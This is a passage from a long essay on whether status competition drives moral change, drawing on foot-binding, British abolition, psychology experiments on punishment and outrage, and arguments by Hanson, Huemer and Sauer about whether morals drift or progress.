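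Invented numbers make his argument easier to follow. Let h be the harm a family avoids by not binding, m the loss if its daughter cannot marry well, and q the share of other families who insist on bound feet. The family will stop binding only if h is greater than q × m. If h is 2 and m is 10, it will stop only when fewer than a fifth of the others insist. Otherwise it will continue, whether or not it privately regrets the practice.

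Reformers lowered q with a pledge. Members of anti-foot-binding societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so members' daughters could marry members' sons. A missionary in Xiamen founded the first such society in 1874. Alicia Little, an English writer, founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895, and Chinese reformers organised their own societies. Reformers also told people that women in other countries did not bind their feet. Mackie cites figures from Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and almost none in 1919. Mackie's theory can also explain why an imperial ban in the 1660s failed within a few years, because a ban does little if each family still expects the others to want bound feet.

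The same pledge would work less well in the parish. If everyone promised to visit for only two hours, anyone who secretly went for three would again look the most devoted, so members would have to keep watching one another. But once enough families had given up foot-binding, nobody gained by going back to it. Competition for rank may have helped make feet smaller in earlier centuries, but by the 1890s many families seem to have been binding simply to keep their daughters marriageable, and that motive disappeared when prospective in-laws no longer wanted bound feet.

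The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives honour a larger part in *The Honor Code* (2010). He examines several moral revolutions, including the ends of duelling, foot-binding and Atlantic slavery, and observes that the arguments against these practices were familiar long before people abandoned them. In his view, the practices ended when people came to see them as dishonourable. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet to impress their neighbours, although educated Chinese had known for centuries that binding was painful. After Japan defeated China in 1895, many educated Chinese also worried about how foreigners saw their country, and reformers wanted to end foot-binding partly to improve China's reputation. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that nothing exposed China to more ridicule than foot-binding.

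This new concern for honour also harmed women whose feet had been bound in girlhood to make them respectable. Some provincial governments sent out inspectors and fined those whose feet were still bound. Unbinding was painful and could not restore a foot whose bones had set decades earlier. Reformers also treated these women with contempt because of their feet.

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue that village mothers bound girls' feet to keep them sitting still at spinning and other handwork that the family could sell. When factories made the same goods cheaply, girls' handwork lost its value and footbinding died out. On this view, neither pledges nor national honour mattered much in the villages where most Chinese women lived.

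The explanations are partly compatible. Losing income from spinning would make binding less attractive, so a smaller change in what other families expected would be enough to end it. They differ on where binding should have stopped first. If Mackie is right, families who married among themselves should have stopped at about the same time, whereas Bossen and Gates would expect villages to stop as their handicrafts failed. The Dingxian figures show how quickly the practice ended, but not which of these explanations fits better. Appiah's evidence comes mostly from educated reformers, who wrote about honour far more than villagers did.

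### British abolition

In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 names. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire. The roughly 800,000 people still enslaved there gained full freedom by 1838, after a period of forced "apprenticeship".

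Many British people had disliked slavery long before 1787 and done nothing about it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution did much to move them to act. British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and Americans replied that British merchants supplied the slaves. Each side used slavery to shame the other. After losing the war, many British people wanted to restore their belief in the nation's virtue, and opposing the slave trade was a way to do it. Brown calls the resulting credit moral capital because people who earned it could use it for other purposes. Some Evangelicals, for example, hoped that leading a popular humane cause would win respect for their wider campaign to make the country more religious, though Brown does not conclude that they were indifferent to the slaves.

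Parts of the campaign against the slave trade were openly fashionable. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a cameo of a kneeling African in chains, and women wore it in bracelets and hairpins. Thomas Clarkson, the abolition committee's chief investigator, was delighted that fashion, usually devoted to worthless things, was for once promoting justice.

Appiah also points to the honour of working people. Slavery associated manual labour with degradation, so British labourers who claimed respect for their own work had reason to feel insulted by it. Appiah distinguishes the esteem people win by doing better than others from the respect they can claim as equals. A country can respect all its workers at once, so a demand for equal respect need not set off an escalating competition for status. It is harder to know how many people signed petitions for this reason, since signatures do not record motives.

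Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain abandoned slavery as its sugar colonies lost their value and industrial interests turned against them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still prospering when Parliament abolished the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. If Drescher is right, economic decline cannot explain the 1807 vote, though it may have mattered more by 1833. The great slave revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 also mattered by then, because it made slavery look dangerous to maintain. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and none to the former slaves.

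Abolitionists' demands grew in a way that resembles ramping up. The committee of 1787 attacked only the slave trade. A new society in 1823 asked for gradual emancipation. The following year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker, published a pamphlet demanding immediate emancipation, and by 1831 the leading campaigners had adopted her position. A sceptic at the time could have compared Heyrick to Cal, who answered a call for the senator's removal by suggesting criminal charges. The sceptic might even have been right about the motives of some who followed her, but people who had spent their lives in slavery still had good reason to want it ended immediately.

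Two features of the campaign against slavery may have kept it from escalating without limit. It had an achievable goal, since Parliament could abolish slavery, whereas a child could never finish repaying a mother in flesh. Campaigners also collected facts about the people they meant to help, which even those who doubted the campaigners' virtue could examine. Clarkson gathered evidence on conditions aboard slave ships, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, described his captivity in his 1789 autobiography.

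### How far the cases support a general claim

| Case | What people admired | Who judged | Who bore the cost | What stopped or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegu | Devotion beyond ordinary care | Neighbours, local historians, at times the state | The person who cut | The court's ruling of 1394 failed; the practice faded in the twentieth century |
| Widow chastity | Fidelity to a dead husband | Officials, writers, local notables | Widows | Honours lost prestige; critics attacked the cult after the empire fell |
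| Foot-binding and its end | Small feet, later a modern nation | Prospective in-laws, later foreigners and reformers | Girls, later older women with bound feet | Pledges, national embarrassment, factory goods |
| British abolition | Benevolence, liberty, respect for labour | The British public, fellow believers, rival nations | Taxpayers, consumers and, in the end, some planters | Parliament granted the demand |

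The widow suicides were a moral disaster and abolition was a great improvement, judged by how much the people affected suffered and what they would have chosen for themselves. Yet people won admiration by promoting each of them. With foot-binding, the desire for status helped to cripple girls for centuries and then helped to end the practice. These cases are evidence against both the claim that status-driven moral change is always corrupt and the claim that it can be relied on to produce progress.

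These four cases cannot be used to estimate how often status-driven change turns out well. Dai chose gegu because it was extreme, and Appiah chose revolutions that had succeeded. A longer list chosen on either basis would have the same bias. Most status-driven changes were probably too unremarkable for anyone to write a book about. The cases are also not independent, because three of the four come from one country, and two of them, widow chastity and foot-binding, governed the conduct of wives.

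The table suggests that competition may be especially dangerous when the people who win honour do not suffer for it and take little interest in those who do. Yang Ziqi could honour a dead widow while removing the lines about poverty from her monument, but Clarkson had to find out what happened on the ships. Gegu fits this hypothesis badly, because the people who cut themselves suffered for it and continued anyway.

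To test the hypothesis, historians would have to choose cases without considering how they turned out. They could take every cause on which large numbers of British people petitioned Parliament between 1787 and 1833, estimate how much status its supporters stood to gain, and only then judge whether the change was for the better. The results would probably be mixed. Parliament voted to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, but in 1829 people across the country sent it thousands of petitions against allowing Catholics to sit as members.

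## What experiments show about status and moral judgement

Experimenters can test, on a small scale, how being watched affects people's moral choices. They hide some participants' choices, reveal others' to someone whose good opinion can earn them money, and compare the two groups. Historians cannot do the same with the campaign against the slave trade to see how many people would still have signed the petitions if nobody had been watching.

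### Punishing strangers to earn trust

People will often accept a loss to punish a wrong done to someone else. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, proposed that people do this partly to show that they are not selfish. As in Spence's account of education, the signal works only if sending it is less of a burden for the people who have the quality it is meant to show, in this case trustworthiness. Jordan and colleagues think it is, for instance because trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them if the offender retaliates.

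A hypothetical example shows how punishing wrongdoing could benefit the punisher. Suppose that half of a hundred strangers are trustworthy, and that a partner gains 1 unit by dealing with a trustworthy person and loses 2 by dealing with a cheat. Choosing at random loses half a unit on average. If 30 of the trustworthy people and 5 of the cheats find punishing easy enough to do it, someone who deals only with punishers gains more than half a unit on average, while someone who deals only with the rest loses more than one unit. People who want to be chosen as partners therefore have a reason to punish.

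Jordan and colleagues tested the idea on online workers. In the first game, one player could share money with another, and an onlooker could pay to punish a player who refused. An observer was then told how someone had acted in that game and decided how much money to entrust to that person. The experimenters tripled the money, and the recipient chose how much to return. Depending on the condition, the person being judged had been able only to punish, only to share, or to do both. Each condition had about 400 pairs.

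| | Only punishing possible | Both possible | Only sharing possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra trust in punishers (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | – |
| Extra money returned by punishers (points) | 8 | none | – |
| Shared | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra trust in sharers (points) | – | 37 | 39 |
| Extra money returned by sharers (points) | – | 22 | 25 |

People earned trust by punishing mainly when they had no better way to show their character, and they punished less when they had one. Anger at selfishness would not by itself predict that drop. The drop could also occur because people who have just given money away may feel they have done enough, but that would not explain why observers then paid so little attention to who had punished. Jordan and colleagues add that punishers need not be trying to impress anyone, since outrage may be all they feel, which agrees with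 Dai's view that people in a moral competition can be sincere.

The experiment did not test escalation. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) came closer in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*. They gave 902 online workers 50 cents each. Some could spend the money on punishing a person who had divided money unfairly, and others could spend it on helping the victim. Some workers acted unobserved, some knew that a future partner would see what they spent, and some also knew that this partner would choose between them and a rival. Compared with unobserved workers, those who were seen spent about 5 cents more, and those who also had a rival spent about 8 cents more. The 3-cent difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

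Two earlier experiments had found that people gave more when they competed to be chosen. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the prize was more certain in those experiments, because the chosen partner received new money, but in their own it depended on a stranger's trust. About a third of their workers misunderstood at least one question about the incentives, though excluding them did not change the result. A more basic limit is that the workers decided without seeing what their rivals had spent, whereas the retired teacher in the parish adds her third hour because she can see that everyone else does two.

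Audiences also trust punishment less than help. When two rivals had spent different amounts, Batistoni's observers chose the more generous helper in 63 of 65 pairs, but the harsher punisher in only 36 of 56. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82 per cent of choices went to bystanders who had compensated a victim. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) found that people who helped without first checking the price were more trustworthy than those who checked, but people who punished without checking were not.

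Profit seems to make punishment an even less reliable signal. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when they paid third parties to punish, the people punished contributed less to others afterwards. The groups did not notice this, and offered even more money for severe punishment. If people react the same way to critics who gain status, harsh criticism may win less obedience than the critics hope. But the groups paid for severe punishment anyway, which gives some reason to doubt that audiences would stop an escalation once it does harm.

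### Learning to be outraged

Social media give people a running count of the approval they receive. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. Half the users had written about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about an airline that had a passenger dragged off a plane. When a user's outraged posts drew twice the usual likes and shares, that user expressed about 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day.

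The effect was small, and even smaller among people with a longer history of posting. Brady and colleagues think it could add up across a large network, but they did not measure this. They also found more outrage among users whose contacts had more extreme politics, regardless of the users' own politics, but this may be because outraged people prefer such contacts. The program classified about three-quarters of posts correctly.

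To test for cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through an imitation news feed, then chose thirty times between an outraged post and a neutral one, knowing they could earn a bonus for collecting likes. On the first choice, those who had seen a feed full of outrage favoured the outraged post by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen a calm feed favoured the neutral post by a little under two to one. Both groups chose outrage more often over the trials when it earned more likes. When people with the calm feed got more likes for neutral posts, they learned to choose those instead.

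People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from approval, depending on what their audience likes. The bonus makes it hard to tell how much they care about approval itself, since anyone would try to find out what earned money. Likes are also an imperfect measure of status, because someone who gets a hundred of them may enjoy the admiration or may take them as evidence that her opinion is correct.

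A recent review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, describes outrage as partly a status signal, because morally charged posts attract so much attention. The attention shows that outrage is rewarded, but not that people express it for the reward.

Brady and colleagues measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. In a later study, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared how outraged message writers reported feeling with how outraged readers thought the writers were. Readers consistently overestimated the outrage, which led them to think the whole network was angrier and more extreme. Such a mistake could speed up the escalation in the parish model, where children form their standard partly from average conduct. If they believe adults visit the sick for four hours when the true average is three, they will grow up with a higher standard than anyone has practised.

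### Enforcing a norm in public

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, used a wine tasting to try to produce the kind of unwanted consensus that Ngo describes. They gave 52 students three cups of the same non-alcoholic wine, one of which they had spoiled with vinegar. Each student read ratings from four other tasters, all invented by the experimenters, who praised one of the unspoiled cups and ranked the other, identical cup below the vinegar one. Just over half the students then rated the cup ranked last worse than the cup the tasters had praised. After each student had answered, one last invented taster broke with the majority and rated the two unspoiled cups the same.

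The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Those who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter higher than the majority in private, but lower in public. Willer and colleagues infer that people who have conformed under pressure condemn a dissenter in order to look like true believers.

A second experiment had much the same result. The researchers gave 76 students a page of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal and attributed it to a Harvard philosopher. Students who judged it privately gave it about 1.6 out of 4, while those who judged it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.7. Again, the students who had praised it marked down the one dissenter only when others could see the marks. In a third experiment, people who read about someone enforcing a norm inferred that the person really believed in the norm.

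These results favour Ngo over Dai, since the students who enforced the norm expressed reservations in private. But few students care deeply about wine. In a pilot with 18 people, the majority praised the vinegar, and the students refused to follow. Willer and colleagues suggest that mild pressure works only on people who are already unsure. Most people are surer that cruelty is wrong than that one wine is better than another, so it may be hard to make them enforce a norm they clearly see is cruel. Pressure may work better for a new moral demand, because people may have no firm opinion about whether a decent person owes the sick two hours or three.

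Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, object that audiences are often alert to enforcers who have something to hide. A parishioner who loudly condemns her neighbours for visiting too little may only make people wonder how she spends her own evenings. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan therefore think that groups may often enforce their norms too little, because few people have a mandate that would put them above suspicion.

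How the members of a group are connected also affects whether an unpopular norm spreads. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated a population in which a few fanatics supported a norm and nearly everyone else opposed it. The norm never took over when everyone was connected to everyone else. It could take over when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but links between distant groups made this less likely. This fits the experience of the campaigners against foot-binding, who told Chinese families that women elsewhere did not bind their feet. However, the simulation shows only what would happen if people followed its rules.

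### Asking people about their motives

A simpler method is to ask people why they talk about morality. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, which Tosi and Warmke helped to write, reports surveys of this kind from six American samples. Two were of undergraduates (361 and 356 people), one was of 499 online workers, and three (1,063, 2,000 and 2,519 people) matched the national population on several characteristics. The researchers distinguished between speaking to gain prestige, by being admired, and speaking to gain dominance, by shaming or silencing opponents. People who reported more of these motives also had more status-seeking personalities and more conflict over politics and morality in their daily lives.

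A survey that asks people about their own motives will miss those who are most deceived about them. It may also count people as grandstanders when they are merely candid or like to think of themselves as influential. It is also unclear whether grandstanding causes the conflict, because someone who is always arguing may come to enjoy winning. The researchers surveyed two of the samples again, one after a month and the other after a week, but about four in ten of the online workers and three in ten of the largest sample did not take part again.

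*Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs* gives some support to Ngo's claim that fear drives excessive status-seeking. In one of its three studies, people with more social anxiety judged moral violations more harshly. The correlation was 0.43, so the two measures shared about 18 per cent of their variation. People's opinion of their own social rank had no such relation to their judgements. This counts against the idea that people of high or low rank are especially moralistic, but it doesn't test the effect of wanting to rise, which people of any rank may do. Social anxiety is largely worry about what others think, so the fear Ngo describes and the concern for standing Dai describes may be partly the same thing.

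### When wrongs become rare

Moral demands can grow without any competition. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and his colleagues published experiments on what they called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its instances become rarer. They showed participants a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants the blue dots gradually became scarce. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the experimenters warned them about the change or offered them money to be consistent.

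Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the doubtful ones. No participant gained admiration by identifying more blue dots or unethical proposals than others did.

In a school where pupils used to fight every day, the teachers might stop the fights and, a few years later, treat a shove in the corridor as violence. Later still, they might use the word for a cruel nickname. Each teacher could have arrived at the wider meaning alone, by comparing what she saw that day with what she had seen lately. A former pupil who came back to visit might still think that the staff were competing to be the most sensitive, and might suspect them of what Tosi and Warmke call trumping up.

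The wider meaning may be justified. A nickname can make a child miserable, and teachers who no longer have to break up fights have time to notice. But the wider meaning misleads them if they conclude that the school is as violent as ever. Levari and colleagues also measured the effect only within a single session, and moral change in a country over many years may not follow the same pattern.

This explanation could help account for why people who had ended gross cruelty began to object to milder kinds, but it does little to account for gegu. Even if neglect of parents became so rare that ordinary inattention seemed shocking, nobody would have to cut her own arm to be attentive. The two causes can also work together. When serious offences are scarce, a person who wants to show a keen moral sense has to find something smaller to condemn, and her neighbours are more likely to agree with her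 if they have widened their categories too.

### Whether the status account can be tested

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, complained to Dai that writers on LessWrong use "status" as a magic word that can explain anything. The reader said that they never define it and that one of their most cited sources is a book about improvised acting. The reader also objected that Dai's remark about people avoiding the subject to protect their own standing lets any behavior count as evidence that status matters to them, since even silence can be put down to self-deception.

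Dai accepted that the reader was right to be wary. He named Storr's book and Geoffrey Miller's *Virtue Signaling* as sources, but conceded that the subject was not very scientific or well studied, unless there was a literature he did not know, and said he would like that to change. He based his belief on behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise, not on whether people talk about status. He sees moral codes that differ widely between communities, people who abandon their values without having found any reason to, and whole communities that become extreme in the same way.

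Another reader thought that status played only a small part in this. Communities differ because they raise their children differently, and people fail to live by their values because they also want other things, such as a hamburger. A community can also become extreme because its moderates leave. Suppose nine parishioners each have a different idea of how many hours a week a good person spends visiting the sick, ranging from one hour to nine. The average is five. If the three with the lowest figures leave the parish, the average rises to six and a half, although nobody has changed her mind or tried to impress anyone.

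Dai's puzzles are therefore good reasons to investigate status, but weak evidence that it explains them. Where competition for status contributes, it may contribute less than upbringing or the departure of moderates. Dai claims that this competition drives morality by default, but supporting that claim would require some idea of how much each factor contributes.

The experiments are less open to the charge of explaining everything. Willer and colleagues said that they would have to reject their hypothesis if privacy made no difference to how conformists treated the dissenter. It would have counted against Jordan and colleagues' theory if people had punished just as much when they could also help. But they also say that a habit of signalling may "spill over" into situations where nobody is watching. That is plausible, since people do not work out who can see them before they get angry. If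 it does spill over, punishment in private no longer counts against the theory. The theory remains testable only if its defenders predict that people will punish more when others are watching, and say roughly how much more.

Testing Dai's claim about escalation requires a longer experiment. Researchers could set up small groups that give to a good cause, and replace one member at a time until none of the founders is left. In half the groups, chosen at random, members would see how much each person gave, while in the rest they would learn only the average amount. The researchers would ask each newcomer, on joining and again on leaving, how much a decent person ought to give, and keep the answers secret.

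If private standards rose just as fast in groups where nobody could see who gave what, that would count heavily against the status account. If gifts rose in the open groups but private standards did not, competition would have changed only behaviour, much as Ngo supposes. Dai's account predicts that both would rise in the open groups, and that the last newcomers would sincerely think the founders had been stingy. The researchers could also vary how often members met serious cases of selfishness, to see how much of any rise was due to the effect Levari found.

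The evidence so far covers periods much shorter than a lifetime. An audience changes whom people punish, what they post and how they treat a dissenter within minutes or from one day to the next. Some of the Twitter histories Brady studied go back years, but they contain only what people chose to say in public. The grandstanding surveys asked about private motives, but the longest gap before people were surveyed again was a month. Researchers have hardly begun to measure how much competition for status changes what people believe over a lifetime, or what they teach their children.

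## Whether moral change has a direction

Experiments are too short to show how morals change over centuries, but the historical record can, and the pattern of change may offer a clue to its cause. If people change their morals mainly to gain status, their views might shift back and forth, as hemlines do, whereas if they are gradually learning what is right, their views should move towards it.

### Hanson's argument for moral drift

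Robin Hanson thinks that morals change without a consistent direction. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts by asking why fashions exist. People who start a lasting innovation gain status by showing that they are clever, well informed and influential. People who start a passing fashion, or join it early, gain status by showing much the same qualities. When enough low-status people have taken it up, the leaders drop it and look for something else. The new fashion need not be better than the old one, as long as it is not clearly worse.

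This last condition explains where fashions flourish. Few people like to admit that they are following a fashion. They prefer to think that the change is an improvement, which they can do only where nobody can prove them wrong. Striped socks go in and out of style because nobody can prove that they look worse than plain ones, while screws do not, because engineers largely agree on what makes a good one. People also disagree about how to weigh one moral consideration against another, which leaves morals open to fashion.

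Hanson then argues that selection among cultures used to limit how far morals could drift. A few centuries ago, the world contained hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures, and famine, disease and war eliminated those whose morals served them badly. Since then, the number of distinct cultures has fallen and each faces less pressure. Societies have also come to admire activists, who gain standing by changing morals. As a result, morals have drifted quickly away from where selection had left them. Clothing fashions also drift, but only as far as people will tolerate the discomfort and expense. A moral fashion can change how much discomfort and expense people are willing to bear, so Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far it could go.

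In the parish model's terms, selection between cultures was an anchor that no longer holds. Hanson's account also allows for the reversals that the model could not produce. Once everyone in the parish visits the sick for three hours, a few leading members might win admiration by arguing that so much visiting is patronising.

The essayist Paul Graham treats moral fashions as brief distortions that would cancel out in an average over many periods, whereas Hanson thinks they resemble a random walk, in which each change starts from where the last one ended. If every step is one unit long and equally likely to go either way, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 units after 100 steps and 20 after 400. Averaging over such a walk will not show where it began.

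Hanson argues from general observation and does not measure how strong selection was or how much standing activists gain. His claim about the past is also open to doubt. Gegu and foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, which had plenty of famine, disease and war. He could reply that China was one large culture and faced less competition than a small tribe, but that would mean selection had weakened in much of the world long before modern activists appeared.

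Hanson judges norms by whether they are adaptive, meaning that they help the group that holds them survive and spread. An adaptive norm can still be vile. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that groups under threat from outsiders often did better by distrusting them and denying them equal standing. They conclude that invalid moral norms are often adaptive and valid ones often maladaptive. If so, morals that have moved away from what selection favoured may have improved. Adaptiveness still matters morally, because a decent society that dies out can do no more good, and Hanson proposes his remedies to address that danger.

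### Wealth and the sense of high rank

In a later post, *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, Hanson suggests a more specific cause, which is that people evolved to judge their rank partly by how much they had. This would have worked well enough when only the powerful had much. Nearly everyone in a rich country now has plenty of food and a warm house, so they may feel and act like members of an ancient elite. Ordinary people used to enforce morals among those they knew and leave the morals of the wider community to kings and priests, but now they campaign about the conduct of strangers. Hanson thinks the same mistake about rank helps explain longer schooling, smaller families, less violence and wider moral concern.

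One of his readers offered a simpler explanation. An economy can produce more food but cannot raise everyone's rank, so as people satisfy their material wants, competition for status takes up more of their attention. This would make moral competition fiercer in rich societies even if no one misjudged their own position.

Hanson's suggestion fits poorly with a finding he reports in *Testing Moral Progress*. Rich nations differ from poor ones in their values, but within a nation, the people who hold rich-nation values most strongly are not richer on average. If people inferred their rank from their own wealth, the richest should show the effect most. Hanson could answer that people respond to their society's wealth instead, but that is a different mechanism from the one he proposed.

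The suggestion that wealth widens moral concern also fits awkwardly with a random walk. If it is right and the world keeps getting richer, morals will move steadily in one direction. Hanson treats a random walk and the effects of wealth as separate possibilities, and both could be at work. But a steady push from wealth would make moral history look much less like fashion.

### What drift and progress predict

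In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a way to tell random change from progress. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. One scale might measure support for racial equality, and another might measure concern with sexual purity. On the random-walk theory, a culture's position on each scale shifts by chance. Trends occur but do not last, and different cultures move in different directions. On the arc-of-history theory, some position on each scale is correct, and cultures tend to approach it. If the correct value is +0.8, a culture that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, then −0.1, slip back to −0.2, and go on to +0.2. A culture already near +0.8 would tend to stay there.

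Schwitzgebel therefore suggests surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia to look for lasting trends and for values that societies rarely abandon once they reach them. He admits that this would be difficult to do well, and nobody has done it yet.

Even a perfect survey might not separate progress from moral escalation. With an anchor of 0.1, the standard in the parish model rose to eleven hours and stayed there. If the parish had inherited a standard of fifteen hours, the same equations and anchor would have lowered it to 14.6 in the next generation and eventually to eleven. Someone studying many such parishes would find a lasting trend, with standards moving toward eleven hours from both above and below. But the standard settles at eleven hours because the desire for status and the anchor balance there, and the patients might want two hours.

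| Cause of moral change | Long trends in one direction? | Values that attract societies? | Societies with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Only by chance | No | Go different ways |
| Learning what is right | Yes | Yes, the correct ones | Grow more alike |
| Escalation | Yes, while competition continues | Yes, wherever competition and anchor balance | May go different ways, because they compete over different things |
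| Growing wealth | Yes, while incomes rise | Yes, but they depend on income | Grow more alike as they get richer |

The last column would be most useful for distinguishing learning from escalation, but it is the hardest to fill in because few societies in the past two centuries have been isolated from the others.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

A reader of Hanson's first post asked why he called the path of morals a random walk when it seemed to lead towards utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a much fuller case that moral change has a direction in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), though he thinks it leads to liberalism. By this he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity, and opposes needless violence and coercion.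 He argues that humanity has become more liberal because liberalism is correct.

Huemer notes that Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today, and that most of the world has abolished judicial torture over the past four centuries. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when he wrote. He also cites slavery, votes for women, racial segregation, execution, war and the end of the European empires, and says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

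Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that moral change is not a random walk: the changes are consistent with one another, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. If attitudes on nine such issues drifted independently, each as likely to become more liberal as less, the chance that all nine would become more liberal would be 1 in 512. He argues that genes cannot explain the trend, because no gene for racism vanished from the American population in the 1960s. If each change had a separate explanation, such as machinery making slavery unprofitable, it would be a coincidence that they all happened at about the same time.

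His own explanation assumes that people have some ability to recognise moral truths by reasoning, as they do with mathematical truths, though bias and upbringing usually overwhelm this ability. In every generation, a few people recognise slightly more than their neighbours and persuade others to accept a small change, so progress doesn't require anyone to see the whole truth. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the state should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, a later generation could see that atheists deserved toleration too.

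Huemer thinks reformers usually win because they reason better than their opponents and have more influence. The intelligence and reflectiveness that help people recognise a bad norm also help them become writers, professors and political leaders. A talented writer who favours tolerance of homosexuality, for example, will change more minds than a steelworker who opposes it.

This part of the argument is weak, because influence can spread bad norms as well as good ones. Ji Chi and Yang Ziqi were educated, energetic and well placed, and they used these advantages to glorify a widow's suicide. Huemer himself rejects the idea that wealth and security make people liberal, noting that the secure and wealthy aristocrats of the past were usually the oppressors. If high position went with moral insight, they should have been among the first to object to oppression. He needs a reason to think influential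 people have become better judges of morality, and a liberal cannot simply cite their liberalism as proof.

Hanson also objects to the comparison with learning. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he points out that a perfectly rational person cannot expect her opinion to move in a particular direction. Suppose a woman in 1780 thinks it 60 per cent likely that slavery is unjust. If she knows that a year of reading will bring her to 70 per cent, she already has a reason to be at 70. She can expect to change her mind, but the possible rises and falls must balance. Rational learning therefore produces a random walk in opinion, so a steady trend counts against the view that people are learning rationally.

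Huemer has a reasonable answer, since he never claims that people are perfectly rational. He thinks they hold badly biased views and can move only a short distance from their culture at a time, so a slow correction would look like a steady trend. But this makes the theory harder to test. Hanson expects moral learning to speed up when people gain more experience or think more, but if bias can delay this learning for any length of time, almost any rate of change will fit the theory.

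Hanson's preferred explanation is wealth. He reports that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is closely tied to national income. Countries move along this scale as they get richer, and move suddenly if they get rich suddenly. He thinks this accounts for most of what Huemer wants to explain. It would also make Huemer's nine issues less independent than the calculation assumed. If wealth pushed all nine the same way, their agreement would be unsurprising.

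Wealth can help people find things out. Rich countries have better telescopes, and that is no reason to doubt their astronomy. Wealth might likewise give people the schooling and safety to think about how they treat others, or it might change their values without improving their judgement. The correlation between income and moral values is consistent with either explanation.

### Copying a prestigious culture

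Members of parliament all over the world wear neckties because they copied the dress of rich and powerful countries, not because each country discovered separately that respectable men wear them. If liberal values spread in the same way, Huemer's long list of countries amounts to little more than one country and others that copied it.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that people can come to agree on morals through causes unrelated to good reasons, so a realist, who believes in objective moral truths, must also show that they came to agree for good reasons. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, lists several causes of agreement that do not require moral truths. Societies bring up their children in similar ways, adopt the same technology, learn from the same disasters and need norms that help strangers cooperate. People also extend principles they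 already hold to new cases to be consistent. Since these processes affect one another, Hopster does not think it a great coincidence that they lead in the same direction. He accepts that the liberal trend is real, but he thinks it is less robust than Huemer believes and partly a product of choosing favourable examples from a Western point of view.

Foreign prestige also helped end foot-binding, but girls were still far better off with unbroken feet. The comparison with neckties therefore weakens Huemer's inference from agreement to truth, but does not show that the values people agreed on are mistaken.

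The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), interprets copying more favourably. He describes Magdeburg, a German trading town whose merchants received special privileges from the emperor in the tenth century. The town gradually developed its own laws, and more than eighty other cities copied them. Under these laws, a court could no longer hold a father responsible for a murder his son committed. Sauer thinks other towns wanted such laws because they worked, since punishing the culprit deters crime better than punishing his relatives. It is also fairer. He adds that freedom and equality are no more Western than mathematics is Arabic, even if one region happened to put them at the centre of its politics first.

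Copying is better evidence of merit when the copiers can see the results and are free to refuse. Prestige tends to spread good and bad customs together, and power can spread them without anyone's admiration. British rule brought laws against sex between men to many colonies, and some kept those laws long after Britain repealed its own. To judge between Sauer and the necktie explanation, historians could look at what societies chose not to copy from a prestigious neighbour, and what they kept after the neighbour lost its prestige. If these societies mostly kept what improved their lives and dropped the rest, that would support Sauer.

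### Progress without a destination

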